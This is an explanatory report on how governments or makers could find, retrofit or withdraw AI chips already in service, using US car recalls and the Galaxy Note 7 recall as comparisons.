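# Locating, Retrofitting and Withdrawing AI Chips Already in Use

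## AI chips in service, and what finding, altering or recalling them would involve

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip numbers from company accounts and analysts' reports. Buyers received roughly 20 million such chips between 2022 and autumn 2025 and have bought millions more since. Once a chip has left the seller, hardly anyone but its owner can say where it is, change how it runs or switch it off.

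Governments might want to find, alter or recall chips already in use for several reasons. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that these rules assume officials can check who uses a chip after the sale and can notice diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user its export approval did not cover. The rules do not provide these abilities. A more ordinary reason is that a maker may discover a defect or security hole when millions of units are already running. Several proposed treaties would limit AI development by controlling the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, observe that officials could track new chips from the factory under such a treaty, but would still have to find the existing ones that nobody declared.

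These purposes require very different degrees of success. An export office is looking for a small share of the chips in use, held by people who are hiding them. A manufacturer with a faulty product wants to reach most units, and most owners will help. A treaty requires reaching nearly all chips, including those whose owners would rather not take part.

### The chip, the server and the building

An accelerator consists of a logic die and stacks of fast memory, packaged together on a substrate and mounted on a board. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components uses this definition, which excludes the host processors that feed the chip data, the network cards and switches, storage, power delivery and cooling. A common server design holds eight accelerators. Nvidia's NVL72 system fills a rack, and Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts it as 72 GPUs. Koopmanschap and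 Barten put the power draw of a site with 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used for comparison, at about 10 megawatts. A site with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container.

Changing a chip after sale means working through something already there, most obviously its firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip or board and starts before the operating system. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power and traffic to other chips. Ansari describes a proposal to adapt these counters and add logic that would enforce a maximum set by a licence. Of the metering designs Ansari compares, this is the cheapest but also the weakest against a hostile owner, because engineers built the counters for debugging and made them accessible through firmware interfaces.

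Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs check firmware for a valid digital signature before loading it, and Nvidia holds the private key that produces those signatures. To put its own code on the chips, a government therefore needs either Nvidia's help or a flaw in the check. Nvidia in turn needs the owner's cooperation, because the owner decides whether to install an update. A separate key inside the chip can sign an attestation, which is a statement of the chip's identity and the state of its firmware.

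Updates and commands can reach chips over network links, and timing a chip's signed reply to a known server can put an upper limit on its distance from that server. But the data centre's operator owns the links and can close them to outsiders. Cutting the electricity is the crudest method, and it works on any model of chip. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the last resort for monitored sites, since an operator can cut power to every chip in a building from a single point. This requires control of the building, and somebody has to keep checking that the power stays off.

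### How many chips there are, and who owns them

Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing on Epoch, count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. They attribute 15.7 million to a known owning company and place about 15% of the total, some 3 million, in facilities that Epoch has identified. These figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than counts of physical chips. Epoch calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, so a Google TPU v7 counts as about 2.3.

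China's share indicates that the 20.2 million figure counts H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Koopmanschap and Barten assign 1.12 million of the 20.2 million, or 5.5%, to China, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives China just over 5% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. China's share of physical chips is far larger. Epoch AI's quarterly sales table lists about 3 million Huawei Ascend chips and Nvidia chips cut down for the Chinese market, roughly 15% of all units. Many of them are Nvidia H20s, each with about 0.15 times the computing power of an H100.

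The number of physical chips is close to the number of H100-equivalents. The sales table, as it stood in January 2026, adds up to about 20.7 million units by the autumn of 2025. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a later cut in the estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, which lowers the total to 19.6 million. The two counts are close by coincidence, because millions of older TPUs that each count as a fifth of an H100 offset Nvidia's B200s, which each count as two and a half. A campaign to visit or update chips has to reach the physical units, while a limit on AI development applies to computing power, and a given percentage of the chips may not hold the same percentage of the computing power.

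All of these numbers are now out of date. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an Epoch analysis from November 2026. The growth was measured across all AI chips sold to date, from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. Epoch's table lists a little over 12 million H100-equivalents up to June 2025, so the total by mid-2026 was about 32 million. The total is higher now, since Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The number of physical chips has probably grown more slowly, because each newer chip counts as more H100-equivalents.

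Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, assuming a one-quarter lag between sale and operation. The rest would have been with server assemblers, in transit or awaiting installation, so they could not respond to network queries and a survey of data centres would miss them.

Five American "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data-centre fleets (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter of the world total, or 5 million H100-equivalents, most of it in its own TPUs. Users often do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes those chips to the cloud companies. Counting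 chips by owner is useful for planning a recall, because the owners control physical access to them.

The trend towards fewer owners may not last. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers had led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026, and Broadcom planned to begin selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

China's total is less certain than the rest. Epoch's figure of just over 5% left out smuggled chips, though Epoch added an estimate for them on April 30, 2026. The figure also excludes computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes a tally that includes both and comes to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents.

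Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows that the 15.7 million "traced" chips were traced statistically, which does not require serial numbers. Nvidia discloses that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts divide that half among the companies, and Epoch checks the result against each company's capital spending before allotting chips in proportion. Nvidia also sells much of its hardware through server makers and distributors, so the first buyer is often not the final one. Errors can reach a million chips. Besides the Trainium2 revision, Epoch found in April 2026 that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" group, which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents.

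A government that could compel companies to open their records would do better than Epoch's 15%, perhaps much better, because the large owners know what chips they have and where. The 15% is also a weak guide to what is possible because Epoch looked only for big sites visible in public sources. Epoch has since added a database that uses customs and production data to estimate how chips are distributed among countries, but it doesn't give their addresses.

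### How long the chips last

Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia data-centre chip at 3 to 6 years, though it acknowledges in *AI Chip Sales* that the exact figures are disputed. On that estimate, a chip sold at the end of 2025 would leave service between the end of 2028 and the end of 2031. Epoch does not subtract retired chips from its totals, but the overcount is small for now because the stock is young. According to iXBT, Nvidia's Blackwell generation made up half of all peak computing power by mid-2026, and Epoch's table shows no Blackwell sales before the last quarter of 2024.

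Any retrofit or recall has to happen within the chips' lifespan, which rules out some methods. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built controls on the chip would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. Such controls might govern the chips of the 2030s, but most of the chips now in service will be gone by the end of those five and a half to eight years. A campaign aimed at chips already installed has to use what is in them today, or equipment that can be attached to their servers.

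Growth in the stock of chips shortens the useful period further. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips sold by mid-2026 would hold 38% of total capacity after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three, even if none of them failed. If a retrofit of those chips took three years to arrange, the feature it added would cover only that 6%, unless chips sold in the meantime were built with it.

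This argument concerns only the relative weight of old chips, though, and old chips don't slow down when newer ones appear. Koopmanschap and Barten note that better algorithms keep lowering the amount of computing needed for a dangerous capability, so a cluster that is harmless in 2026 might matter in 2029. A chip that one owner retires can also go to a second buyer unknown to the first seller. Waiting for the installed chips to wear out is therefore a poor plan for a treaty, although it is a reasonable one for a hardware flaw.

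### Recall, retrofit and withdrawal

A recall is a campaign by a maker or regulator to repair, replace, refund or disable units already in owners' hands, whether or not the units are sent back. A retrofit is a change made to a unit after sale, through software, firmware or added hardware. Withdrawal means taking installed units out of use by return, removal, verified switch-off or destruction, though EU product law uses "withdrawal" more narrowly, to mean stopping supply. Retrofits and withdrawals are done to individual chips, and one recall may involve both, such as new firmware for owners who accept it and removal of models that cannot take it.

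Whatever the remedy, the campaign has to find the units, get at them and finish the work, and it loses some at each step:

share dealt with = share located × share reachable × share completed

A unit is located when the people running the campaign know who has it and where. The reachable share is the fraction of located units that the campaign can get to by network, by post, with a technician or with a court order. The completed share is the fraction of reachable units on which somebody has done the work and confirmed it. Because each share is a fraction of the units left by the previous step, the shares can be multiplied even when the same owners cause trouble at every step. Regulators' published "completion rates" usually refer to all affected units, so they correspond to the left-hand side of the formula, not its last term.

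A campaign that does well, with a 90% success rate at each of three steps, would deal with 73% of chips overall (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73). Out of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, it would miss 5.4 million. That is more than Google's entire holding at the end of 2025. It is also more than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were using at the time, which Epoch's best guess puts below 4 million.

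The table compares this example with others. Two of them use Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for the share of chips located and keep 90% for the later steps. Another assumes that the five hyperscalers comply fully and nobody else does anything.

| Case | Located | Reachable | Completed | Dealt with | Left, of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at each step | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 5.4 million |
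| 99% at each step | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.6 million |
| Located by owning company | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 7.4 million |
| Located by identified facility | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 17.6 million |
| Five hyperscalers only | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 5.8 million |

Full compliance by five companies would cover almost as many chips as a very good campaign directed at every owner in the world. That may be enough for a hardware flaw, since the chips left over are mainly a problem for their owners. It would achieve almost nothing for export enforcement, because the diverted chips are among the 29% that those companies don't hold. Under a treaty, the outcome would depend on how the remaining chips are spread. Even the 600,000 left by the 99% campaign would fill sixty sites of 10,000, and there is no reason to expect them to be scattered at random, because an owner with something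 to hide is harder to locate and less likely to grant access or allow the work to be completed.

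## Car recalls: Takata airbags and Volkswagen diesels

Cars are the best-documented case of legally required recalls. American owners register their vehicles with a state, makers must repair safety defects for free, and hardly anyone hides a car to avoid a repair. Even so, about fifteen months after repairs became available, makers had dealt with only about 62% of the cars in the major manufacturers' recalls of 2018 to 2022, according to *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), a study by the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

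### How a US car recall works

A recall starts when the maker or NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or fails a federal safety standard. The maker files a report identifying the vehicles and its plan for a free remedy. It must write to owners by first-class post within 60 days. If the repair is not ready by then, it sends an interim letter and a second one later. It reports progress to NHTSA quarterly for two years, then annually for three. In 2023 NHTSA handled 1,000 recalls, covering more than 39 million vehicles and pieces of equipment.

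Most car owners have no legal duty to get recall repairs done. Federal law requires this only of rental car companies, according to Smart Cities Dive, a news site on city policy.

Makers find owners through the vehicle identification number (VIN), a unique code on every car. The maker knows which VINs left the factory with the faulty part, and state registration records link each VIN to a name and address, but the contact details makers get can be incomplete or out of date. John Buretta, a former prosecutor who monitored the Takata airbag recalls, explains in *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (2020) that many makers believed they were getting everything the states held, when they had bought a basic package in which an algorithm picks one contact per car. After an insurer takes title to a car, the car can also change hands up to four times before the state records a new owner.

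NHTSA measures the result with a standard formula:

completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

Cars that a dealer inspects and finds sound count as remedied. The makers supply all the numbers, and NHTSA cannot verify them. NHTSA leaves exported and stolen cars out of the completion rate, which makes sense for a safety regulator but would badly mislead an export office looking for AI chips. Suppose smugglers have moved 20 of every 100 chips abroad and a campaign deals with 72 of the other 80. NHTSA's formula would give a completion rate of 90%, although the campaign had reached only 72% of all the chips and none of the smuggled ones.

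### Older cars and late repairs

Recall completion rates fall steeply as cars get older. The rates below are for recalls from 2018 to 2022, measured after five quarterly reports. NHTSA groups recalls by the age of the oldest car in each, because manufacturers do not break their figures down by model year.

| Age of oldest car in the recall | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| 0–3 years | 84.1% |
| 4–9 years | 62.6% |
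| 10 years or more | 34.2% |

NHTSA's likely explanation is that new cars go to the maker's dealers for servicing and warranty work, and those dealers have the first buyer's contact details. Older cars change owners and go elsewhere for repairs.

Fewer cars are also fixed when the remedy is delayed. About 67% of cars get the remedy when the maker has it ready within 60 days of reporting the defect, compared with about 45% when it takes a year. NHTSA tested 13 possible predictors on 3,297 recalls and kept three for its statistical model: the manufacturer, the age of the oldest car and the delay before a remedy. It left out the number of cars in the recall and words such as "fire" or "death" in the description of the risk. The model comes within ten percentage points of the true rate for 61% of recalls. NHTSA has no data on some factors that might explain more of the variation, such as owners'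 incomes and how dangerous they think a defect is.

Recalls work less well for older cars mainly because the maker loses touch with the owner, and that can happen with an AI chip within months. Most AI chips are under three years old, but even a new one that has passed through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller may be about as hard to trace as a ten-year-old car.

### Takata: the defect and the shortage of parts

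Takata, a Japanese supplier, used ammonium nitrate to inflate its airbags. Heat and humidity degrade this propellant over the years, according to *NHTSA Aims to Speed Up Takata Airbag Repairs*, a 2016 Cars.com article. It can then explode with too much force, burst the inflator and spray metal at the people in the car. The defect has killed at least 28 people in the United States and injured more than 400 since 2009. All 28 deaths involved inflators without a drying agent, as *Honda, Toyota recall 1.6 million vehicles over Takata airbag rupture risk* (2026) reports.

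US recalls cover about 67 million Takata airbag inflators in vehicles from 19 makers, and the worldwide figure is above 100 million, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The number of vehicles is smaller because some have two inflators. Axios (2020) reported an earlier US total of 56 million inflators in 41.6 million vehicles.

The Takata recalls started slowly because replacement inflators were scarce. By November 2014, carmakers had recalled 8 million cars and repaired 6% of them, according to Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014). Other companies made inflators, but Toyota told NHTSA that the parts had to be tuned to each vehicle. Nissan called substitutes "not feasible" because they would need re-engineering and safety validation.

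In November 2015 NHTSA took over the scheduling. It eventually sorted the vehicles into 12 priority groups and divided the country into three climate zones. Zone A, the hottest and most humid, covered five territories and nine states, including Florida, Texas and California. Scarce parts went first to older cars that had spent years in the heat, and the last two groups did not have to enter the recall until 2020. Rationing by risk was surely right when parts were short, but it left millions of owners waiting for a repair. NHTSA suspects that such waits discourage owners from getting the repair, but it lacks the data to measure the effect.

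NHTSA wanted every car in the riskiest groups repaired by the end of 2017, but twelve automakers missed the deadline. By May 2018 they had repaired 65% of 20 million top-priority vehicles, according to FenderBender's *NHTSA Wants to Meet with Automakers about Missing Takata Recall Deadline* (2018).

### Takata's completion rate over time

The recall kept growing while mechanics worked through it. In September 2017, 43 million inflators were under recall and 25 million still had to be replaced, according to the monitor's figures in Claims Journal (2017). A year later the backlog was down to 16.7 million, but 10 million more inflators were due to be added in January 2019, according to Insurance Journal's *16.7 Million Recalled Takata Air Bags Still Unrepaired and on U.S. Roads* (2018). The sources use slightly different counting methods, so the totals in the table do not match exactly.

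| Date | Inflators under recall | Outstanding | Share dealt with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 46 million | 33.5 million | 27% | *NHTSA Aims to Speed Up Takata Airbag Repairs* |
| September 2017 | 43 million | 25 million | 42% | Claims Journal |
| December 2018 | 50 million | 16.7 million | 67% | Insurance Journal |
| January 2020 | 56 million | 15.9 million | 72% | Axios |
| December 2020 | 61 million | 11 million | 82% | Buretta |

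Mechanics replaced more than 7 million inflators in 2019, yet the backlog shrank by less than a million. The last row leaves out about 6 million General Motors vehicles that NHTSA had just added to the recall. Buretta's own headline figure, 79%, covers the ten priority groups that had been under recall longest.

Recall completion rates varied widely between makers. NHTSA reports a completion rate of 12.2% for Mercedes-Benz's Takata recalls after five quarters, compared with 70.2% for its other recalls. Stellantis, the parent of Chrysler, has now repaired more than 6.6 million vehicles, about 95% of those it recalled, according to WHMI's *Stellantis Issues 'Do Not Drive' Alert for 225,000 Older US Vehicles* (2026).

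More than 5 million vehicles nationwide still had defective inflators in February 2026, according to the vehicle-history company CARFAX (*225,000 More Vehicles Receive "Do Not Drive" Warning for Takata Airbags*, 2026). A later CARFAX count, published in the trade newsletter Dealership Guy, is 4.8 million, down from 6 million two years earlier but still about one in nine of the vehicles recalled. Some of the decline must come from owners scrapping old cars, which lowers the count without any repair.

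The recalls continued in November 2026, when Honda and Toyota recalled another 1.6 million vehicles whose inflators do contain a drying agent. None of these inflators had ruptured, but tests and computer models showed early signs of decay. Honda limited its recall to cars sold or registered in the 14 states and territories of the old Zone A, so a registration record can show roughly where a car has been used as well as who owns it. Toyota does not expect replacement parts until early 2027.

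### The owners who were hardest to reach

Buretta found that recall campaigns for older cars usually stall after about 60% of the cars have been repaired. Registration data was wrong for roughly half of the rest, or about a fifth of all recalled cars, even at makers that updated it often. Canvassers who then searched other records, such as insurance files, utility bills and repair-shop accounts, found the right owner up to 45% of the time. At that rate, about 11% of the recalled cars would still have no known owner.

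Resale is the main reason owners' addresses go out of date. Between 20% and 30% of the ownership records for unrepaired older cars change in a single year. Two carmakers found that 73% of the new addresses they turned up were due to a change of owner, according to a year-end update from NHTSA in 2018. The average model year of the unrepaired cars was 2007.

Other owners did not get their cars repaired even after they were found. Honda tried more than 300 times to reach the owner of a 2002 Accord that it had recalled in 2011. The car was never repaired and later crashed in Kentucky. When one maker sent people to ask owners why they had waited, 29% had not grasped the urgency, 28% did not use dealers and 14% could not do without the car. Another 29% said the car no longer ran. Similarly, some of the chips that a survey failed to find would probably be in storage or no longer work.

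### What raised the response

At first, most carmakers sent owners an occasional letter in technical English. Buretta's team and NHTSA pushed them to write at least monthly, in plain words and through several channels, and completion rates rose past the usual plateau. The sender also mattered. Eighteen states let carmakers send letters under the motor-vehicle department's logo, reaching more than 6.5 million owners. In Arkansas and Ohio, repairs were roughly three times what the monitor expected without the letters. The effect of a mailing typically lasted about four weeks.

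These increases start from a low base. In one maker's trial, letters sent to addresses from registration records led to repairs on fewer than 2% of the remaining cars, compared with between 13% and 20% for letters sent to addresses from insurers' files. Much of the apparent apathy was probably due to letters going to the wrong person. Virginia's electronic toll operator, which needs working contact details to bill drivers, emailed 37,000 account holders, which led to an eightfold rise in repairs.

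Home visits worked even better. In the first trial, in Houston in late 2016, 85% of the owners canvassers spoke to made a repair appointment. That figure excludes owners who were not at home or had moved, and it counts appointments, not completed repairs. Half of the owners surveyed said they would travel no more than ten miles to a dealer, and 38% said they would wait no longer than two hours. Sending a mechanic to the owner helped. When one maker ran two canvassing trials and offered repairs at home in only one, that trial's completion rate was 11 percentage points higher.

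The bluntest warning was to stop driving. Stellantis issued it for 276,000 vehicles in November 2022, after reports of three deaths that year, and again in February 2026 for the 225,000 vehicles it had yet to repair. Both warnings covered the Dodge Magnum, Dodge Challenger and Chrysler 300, so some owners had probably ignored the first. The effect of such warnings is hard to isolate because makers also used home visits and dedicated callers to reach owners of the riskiest cars.

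None of these measures compels an owner to act. On December 1, 2026, after more than a decade of recall letters, Eric Green asked officials in 56 states and territories to refuse registration renewals, inspections and title transfers for unrepaired cars, according to ClubAlfa's *Takata, millions of "ticking timebombs" are still on US roads*. Green is the trustee of a fund that compensates Takata's victims. Under his proposal, states could use registration to enforce the recall as well as to find owners' addresses.

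### Volkswagen: paying owners to give up their cars

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had used secret software to cheat emissions tests on its diesels. Unlike the cars with Takata airbags, these cars worked well for their drivers. The harm fell on everyone who breathed the exhaust, so owners had little reason of their own to hand the cars in. The owner of an AI chip would likewise have little reason to hand it in if a government recalled it for reasons the owner did not share.

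A federal court approved the main settlement on October 25, 2016, according to the first report of the Independent Claims Supervisor (2016), whom the court appointed to check compliance. Volkswagen had to offer to buy back every owner's car and to let every lessee end the lease early for free. It could also offer to modify the cars, but only if the federal and Californian environmental regulators approved the modification. Under the target set out by the FTC, the consumer-protection agency that negotiated part of the deal, Volkswagen had to buy back, modify or end the leases on at least 85% of the 2.0-litre cars, or pay more into a fund for reducing pollution.

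That clause put the risk of a poor response on Volkswagen. In an ordinary recall, a carmaker that sends the recall letters and has the parts ready has met its basic duties even if few owners bring their cars in. Volkswagen would have paid for each shortfall, so it had good reason to make the offer attractive. Owners of the 475,000 2.0-litre cars could get between $5,100 and $10,000 on top of the car's estimated value, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Consumers Received $9.8 Billion in Volkswagen Diesel Settlements* (2020).

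Volkswagen narrowly met the target, reaching 85.1% by the second anniversary of the settlement, according to Green Car Reports, a motoring site. By then it had spent more than $7.4 billion and bought back more than 350,000 of the 2.0-litre cars. The site describes the 85.1% as cars bought back, but 350,000 is only 74% of the 475,000 total, so the official rate almost certainly includes modified cars and cancelled leases. About 70,000 cars were still outstanding.

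According to the FTC, 86% of those who completed a claim chose a buyback or an early end to their lease over a repair. That figure covers the whole programme of more than 550,000 vehicles, which also included larger diesels. Volkswagen paid consumers more than $9.5 billion, and Bosch, which supplied diesel parts, paid over $300 million. For the 2.0-litre cars alone, the spending works out at roughly $21,000 for each car bought back.

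A buyback did not always take the car off the road for good. Green Car Reports showed a 2011 Volkswagen estate back on sale after emissions repairs. This suited the settlement's purpose of stopping the pollution. A treaty that used buybacks of AI chips to reduce computing power would need to have the chips destroyed or locked up, so resale could not recover any of the cost.

Volkswagen achieved in about two years what took the Takata recalls five. The comparison is somewhat favourable to Volkswagen, because its cars were fairly new and it could pay owners without waiting for spare parts. But the money clearly motivated people. Carmakers in the Takata recalls also tried payment on a small scale. When they alerted independent garages and paid them as well, nearly half of the identified cars were repaired, two to three times the rate without payment.

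### Repairs sent over the air

A growing number of car recalls need no visit to a dealer because the maker can send new software to the car over a wireless network, though the legal process is the same. NHTSA counts any recall with an over-the-air remedy as "high risk" for monitoring, along with recalls involving airbags or a risk of death.

The largest well-known recall carried out by software update is Tesla's, which covered about 2 million US cars in December 2023 and addressed weak safeguards against inattentive drivers in its Autopilot system. A maker that can update cars remotely does not need owners' correct postal addresses, and it can see which cars have installed the update. But an installed update may not cure the defect. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's update was adequate, after crashes in cars that already had it. The agency also noted that owners had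 to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

Phone makers have a similar connection to their products and have used it in recalls. With AI chips, the data centre's operator would have to agree to the update, whereas Tesla mostly did not need car owners' agreement.

### How chips compare with cars

A car recall has advantages that a chip recall would lack. States register cars and record most changes of owner, while no public register links AI chips to their holders. The law requires car makers to find owners and pay for repairs, but no US agency has a comparable general power over AI chips. Car makers also have more than 19,000 franchised dealers across all 50 states to do Takata repairs.

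A few companies own most AI chips, which is a great advantage in a recall. Carmakers replacing Takata airbags had to persuade tens of millions of households to bring in their cars, and many of those households had moved or sold the car. A technician with access to one large data centre can work on thousands of chips without making an appointment for each. Congress left private motorists free to ignore recalls but bound rental car companies, which own large fleets and rent them to people who cannot inspect them. Cloud companies similarly own large numbers of chips and rent them to customers who cannot inspect them.

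But professional owners can be harder to deal with than households. A household loses an afternoon when its car is in the workshop, while a cloud company loses revenue for every hour that a cluster is down and has lawyers who can contest a recall. If the remedy were a replacement chip, a shortage like Takata's would be likely, because the same factories would have to supply both the recall and new customers. There would also be less time, because the Takata recalls took about six years to get from 6% of cars to roughly 80% of inflators, and most AI chips will not last that long.

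Car and chip recalls differ most in the last few per cent of units. ClubAlfa reports that the people still driving with Takata inflators seem to be disproportionately young, elderly, poor or not fluent in English, and many don't know that anything is wrong. Finding their correct address, visiting them or sending a mechanic to their home can still get the inflator replaced. Someone holding smuggled chips knows they are smuggled, and a recall letter would only give that person a reason to move them.

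## Consumer recalls: the Galaxy Note 7 and remote disabling

In 2016 Samsung recalled every Galaxy Note 7, a smartphone whose battery could catch fire. The American response rate reached 97% less than five months after Samsung's first announcement, according to *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye* (Kaye, 2017). Kaye chaired the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator for most household goods. Its staff find that the response rate among owners of recalled goods is usually about 6%. Samsung also used a software update to stop the remaining phones from charging, a tool that the carmakers replacing Takata airbags lacked.

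### Two faulty batteries

The Note 7 went on sale on August 19, 2016, and reports of fires soon followed. Samsung traced them to batteries from one of its two suppliers. On September 2 it announced a worldwide exchange of the 2.5 million phones shipped by then and put the other supplier's battery in the replacements.

Both suppliers' batteries were faulty, in different ways. A lithium-ion battery of this type holds two long strips of foil, one positive and one negative, rolled up with a thin insulating layer between them. If the foils touch, the battery short-circuits and heats up. *Samsung Reveals Root Cause of Galaxy Note7 Battery Fires* (Humrick, 2017) reports that the outer pouch of the first supplier's batteries was too small and bent the negative foil at one corner. In the second supplier's batteries, poor welding left sharp points of metal that could reach the negative foil, and some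 batteries also lacked a strip of protective tape.

Samsung had the consultancy Exponent examine the replacement batteries, which came from a second supplier. White (2017), in *Samsung Recall Support Note7 Investigation Root Cause Analysis*, reports that Exponent's initial analysis found nothing wrong with them. The welding defect appeared only in batteries made later. A hurried retrofit of AI chips would carry the same risk, because tests on early samples of a new part are weak evidence of the quality of later batches.

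### From exchange to full recall

The CPSC made the American recall official on September 15. It covered about 1 million phones, priced between $850 and $890, according to the CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Due to Serious Fire and Burn Hazards* (2016). Owners could check whether their phone was affected by entering its IMEI, a number unique to each handset, on Samsung's website. Those with affected phones could choose a refund, another model or a new Note 7.

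Samsung also used the phones themselves to inform owners. An update in September made recalled phones show a safety warning whenever the owner switched them on or charged them, according to Samsung (2016). Replacement phones showed a green battery icon to indicate that they were safe. About half of the recalled American phones had been returned by September 22, and 90% of owners were choosing another Note 7, according to Samsung's *About Half of Recalled Galaxy Note7 Phones Already Exchanged* (2016). Five days later, the share of phones returned in the United States and South Korea had passed 60%, Fortune (2016) reported.

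Then replacement phones began to overheat too. Samsung stopped sales and exchanges on October 10 and discontinued the model the next day. The second American recall, on October 13, covered all 1.9 million phones, including the original million and any phone with the green icon, according to CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016). Owners could no longer choose another Note 7 as a replacement. Samsung (2016) offered a bill credit of up to $100 to owners who switched to another Samsung phone, and $25 to those who chose a refund or a different brand.

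From October 15, the Department of Transportation banned the Note 7 from all flights to, from and within the United States. Airlines had to refuse boarding to anyone carrying one, and passengers who hid one in their luggage risked prosecution (DOT, 2016). The order also covered air cargo, so Samsung needed a special permit to ship returned phones by road. Recall law mostly puts duties on companies, but the flight ban made it inconvenient for owners to keep the phone. Federal law also barred them from selling it, because the ban on selling recalled products applies to everyone.

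### Capping the battery, then shutting off the phone

A short circuit is most dangerous when the battery is nearly full, so limiting the charge lowers the risk of fire. Fortune (2016) reported that Samsung planned such a limit for South Korea as early as September. In November it announced an American update that would stop phones from charging beyond 60%. The update also produced a reminder whenever the owner charged the phone, restarted it or turned on the screen.

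On December 9 Samsung announced the last step, an update that would prevent charging altogether and stop the Note 7 from working as a mobile device. The table gives the American return rates around the time of these measures. Samsung reported the November figure and the ones immediately before and after it, and Kaye gave the last. The numbers of missing phones are calculated from the CPSC's totals.

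| Date | Phones under recall | Share returned | Still missing | Latest measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 22, 2016 | 1 million | about 50% | 500,000 | Replacements in shops |
| November 4, 2016 | 1.9 million | nearly 85% | 285,000 | Full recall and flight ban |
| December 9, 2016 | 1.9 million | over 93% | 133,000 | Charging capped at 60% |
| January 24, 2017 | 1.9 million | 97% | 57,000 | Charging disabled |

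The 1.9 million total is a count of phones, so an owner who exchanged one Note 7 for another is counted twice. If Samsung's later return rates use that total, the second recall began with more than a quarter of the phones already returned, because half a million had come back in September.

Owners in the United States returned most phones before Samsung disabled any there. They returned roughly 76,000 more between December 9 and January 24, over half of the phones that had not yet come back. The disabling update probably led to many of these returns, but Samsung and the carriers were also contacting owners and offering money at the time. Digital Trends reported that Samsung's mobile chief put the worldwide return rate at 96% of about 3 million phones.

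The failure cut Samsung's operating profit by $5.3 billion, according to Fortune's *Samsung Explains Why Its Galaxy Note 7 Smartphones Kept Bursting Into Flames* (2017). That is nearly $1,800 for each phone sold, about twice the retail price, though much of the loss presumably came from lost sales. Kaye noted that Samsung had more people working on the battery investigation than the CPSC had employees. A regulator that small depends on the manufacturer for most of the investigation.

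### Verizon's objection

Samsung could write the disabling update but relied on mobile carriers to distribute it. AT&T, Sprint and T-Mobile agreed to do so, but Verizon (2016) refused on the day of Samsung's announcement. It argued that the update would endanger customers who had no other phone, because they could not reach family, emergency services or a doctor during the holiday travel season. Verizon still wanted customers to stop using the phone and return it.

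Within a week Verizon reversed its decision without explaining why, according to Pressman's *Verizon Now Also Decides To Kill Remaining Note 7 Phones* (2016). Verizon (2016) announced that it would wait until January 5, after the holidays, to send the update. T-Mobile began sending it in late December, AT&T also chose January 5, and Sprint waited until January 8, according to Pressman's *T-Mobile Starts Sending Out Killer Update for Samsung Galaxy Note 7* (2016).

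Verizon's objection was reasonable, because disabling a dangerous device can also create danger, and the company sending the command doesn't know what each owner is using the device for. A delay of two or three weeks gave people time to replace their phones, but it also left them carrying a fire hazard over the holidays. The same problem would arise with AI chips that run a service people depend on.

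Even then, "thousands" of Verizon customers were still using a Note 7 in mid-January, having somehow avoided the update, according to Pressman's *Thousands of Verizon Customers Won't Turn in Samsung Galaxy Note 7 Phones* (2017). Because the update worked only once it was on the phone, Verizon planned to use its own network to connect every outgoing call from these phones to customer service, except emergency calls to 911. The exception largely answered Verizon's earlier objection. Verizon also warned that it might bill these customers for the full price of the phone, since they had already received refunds.

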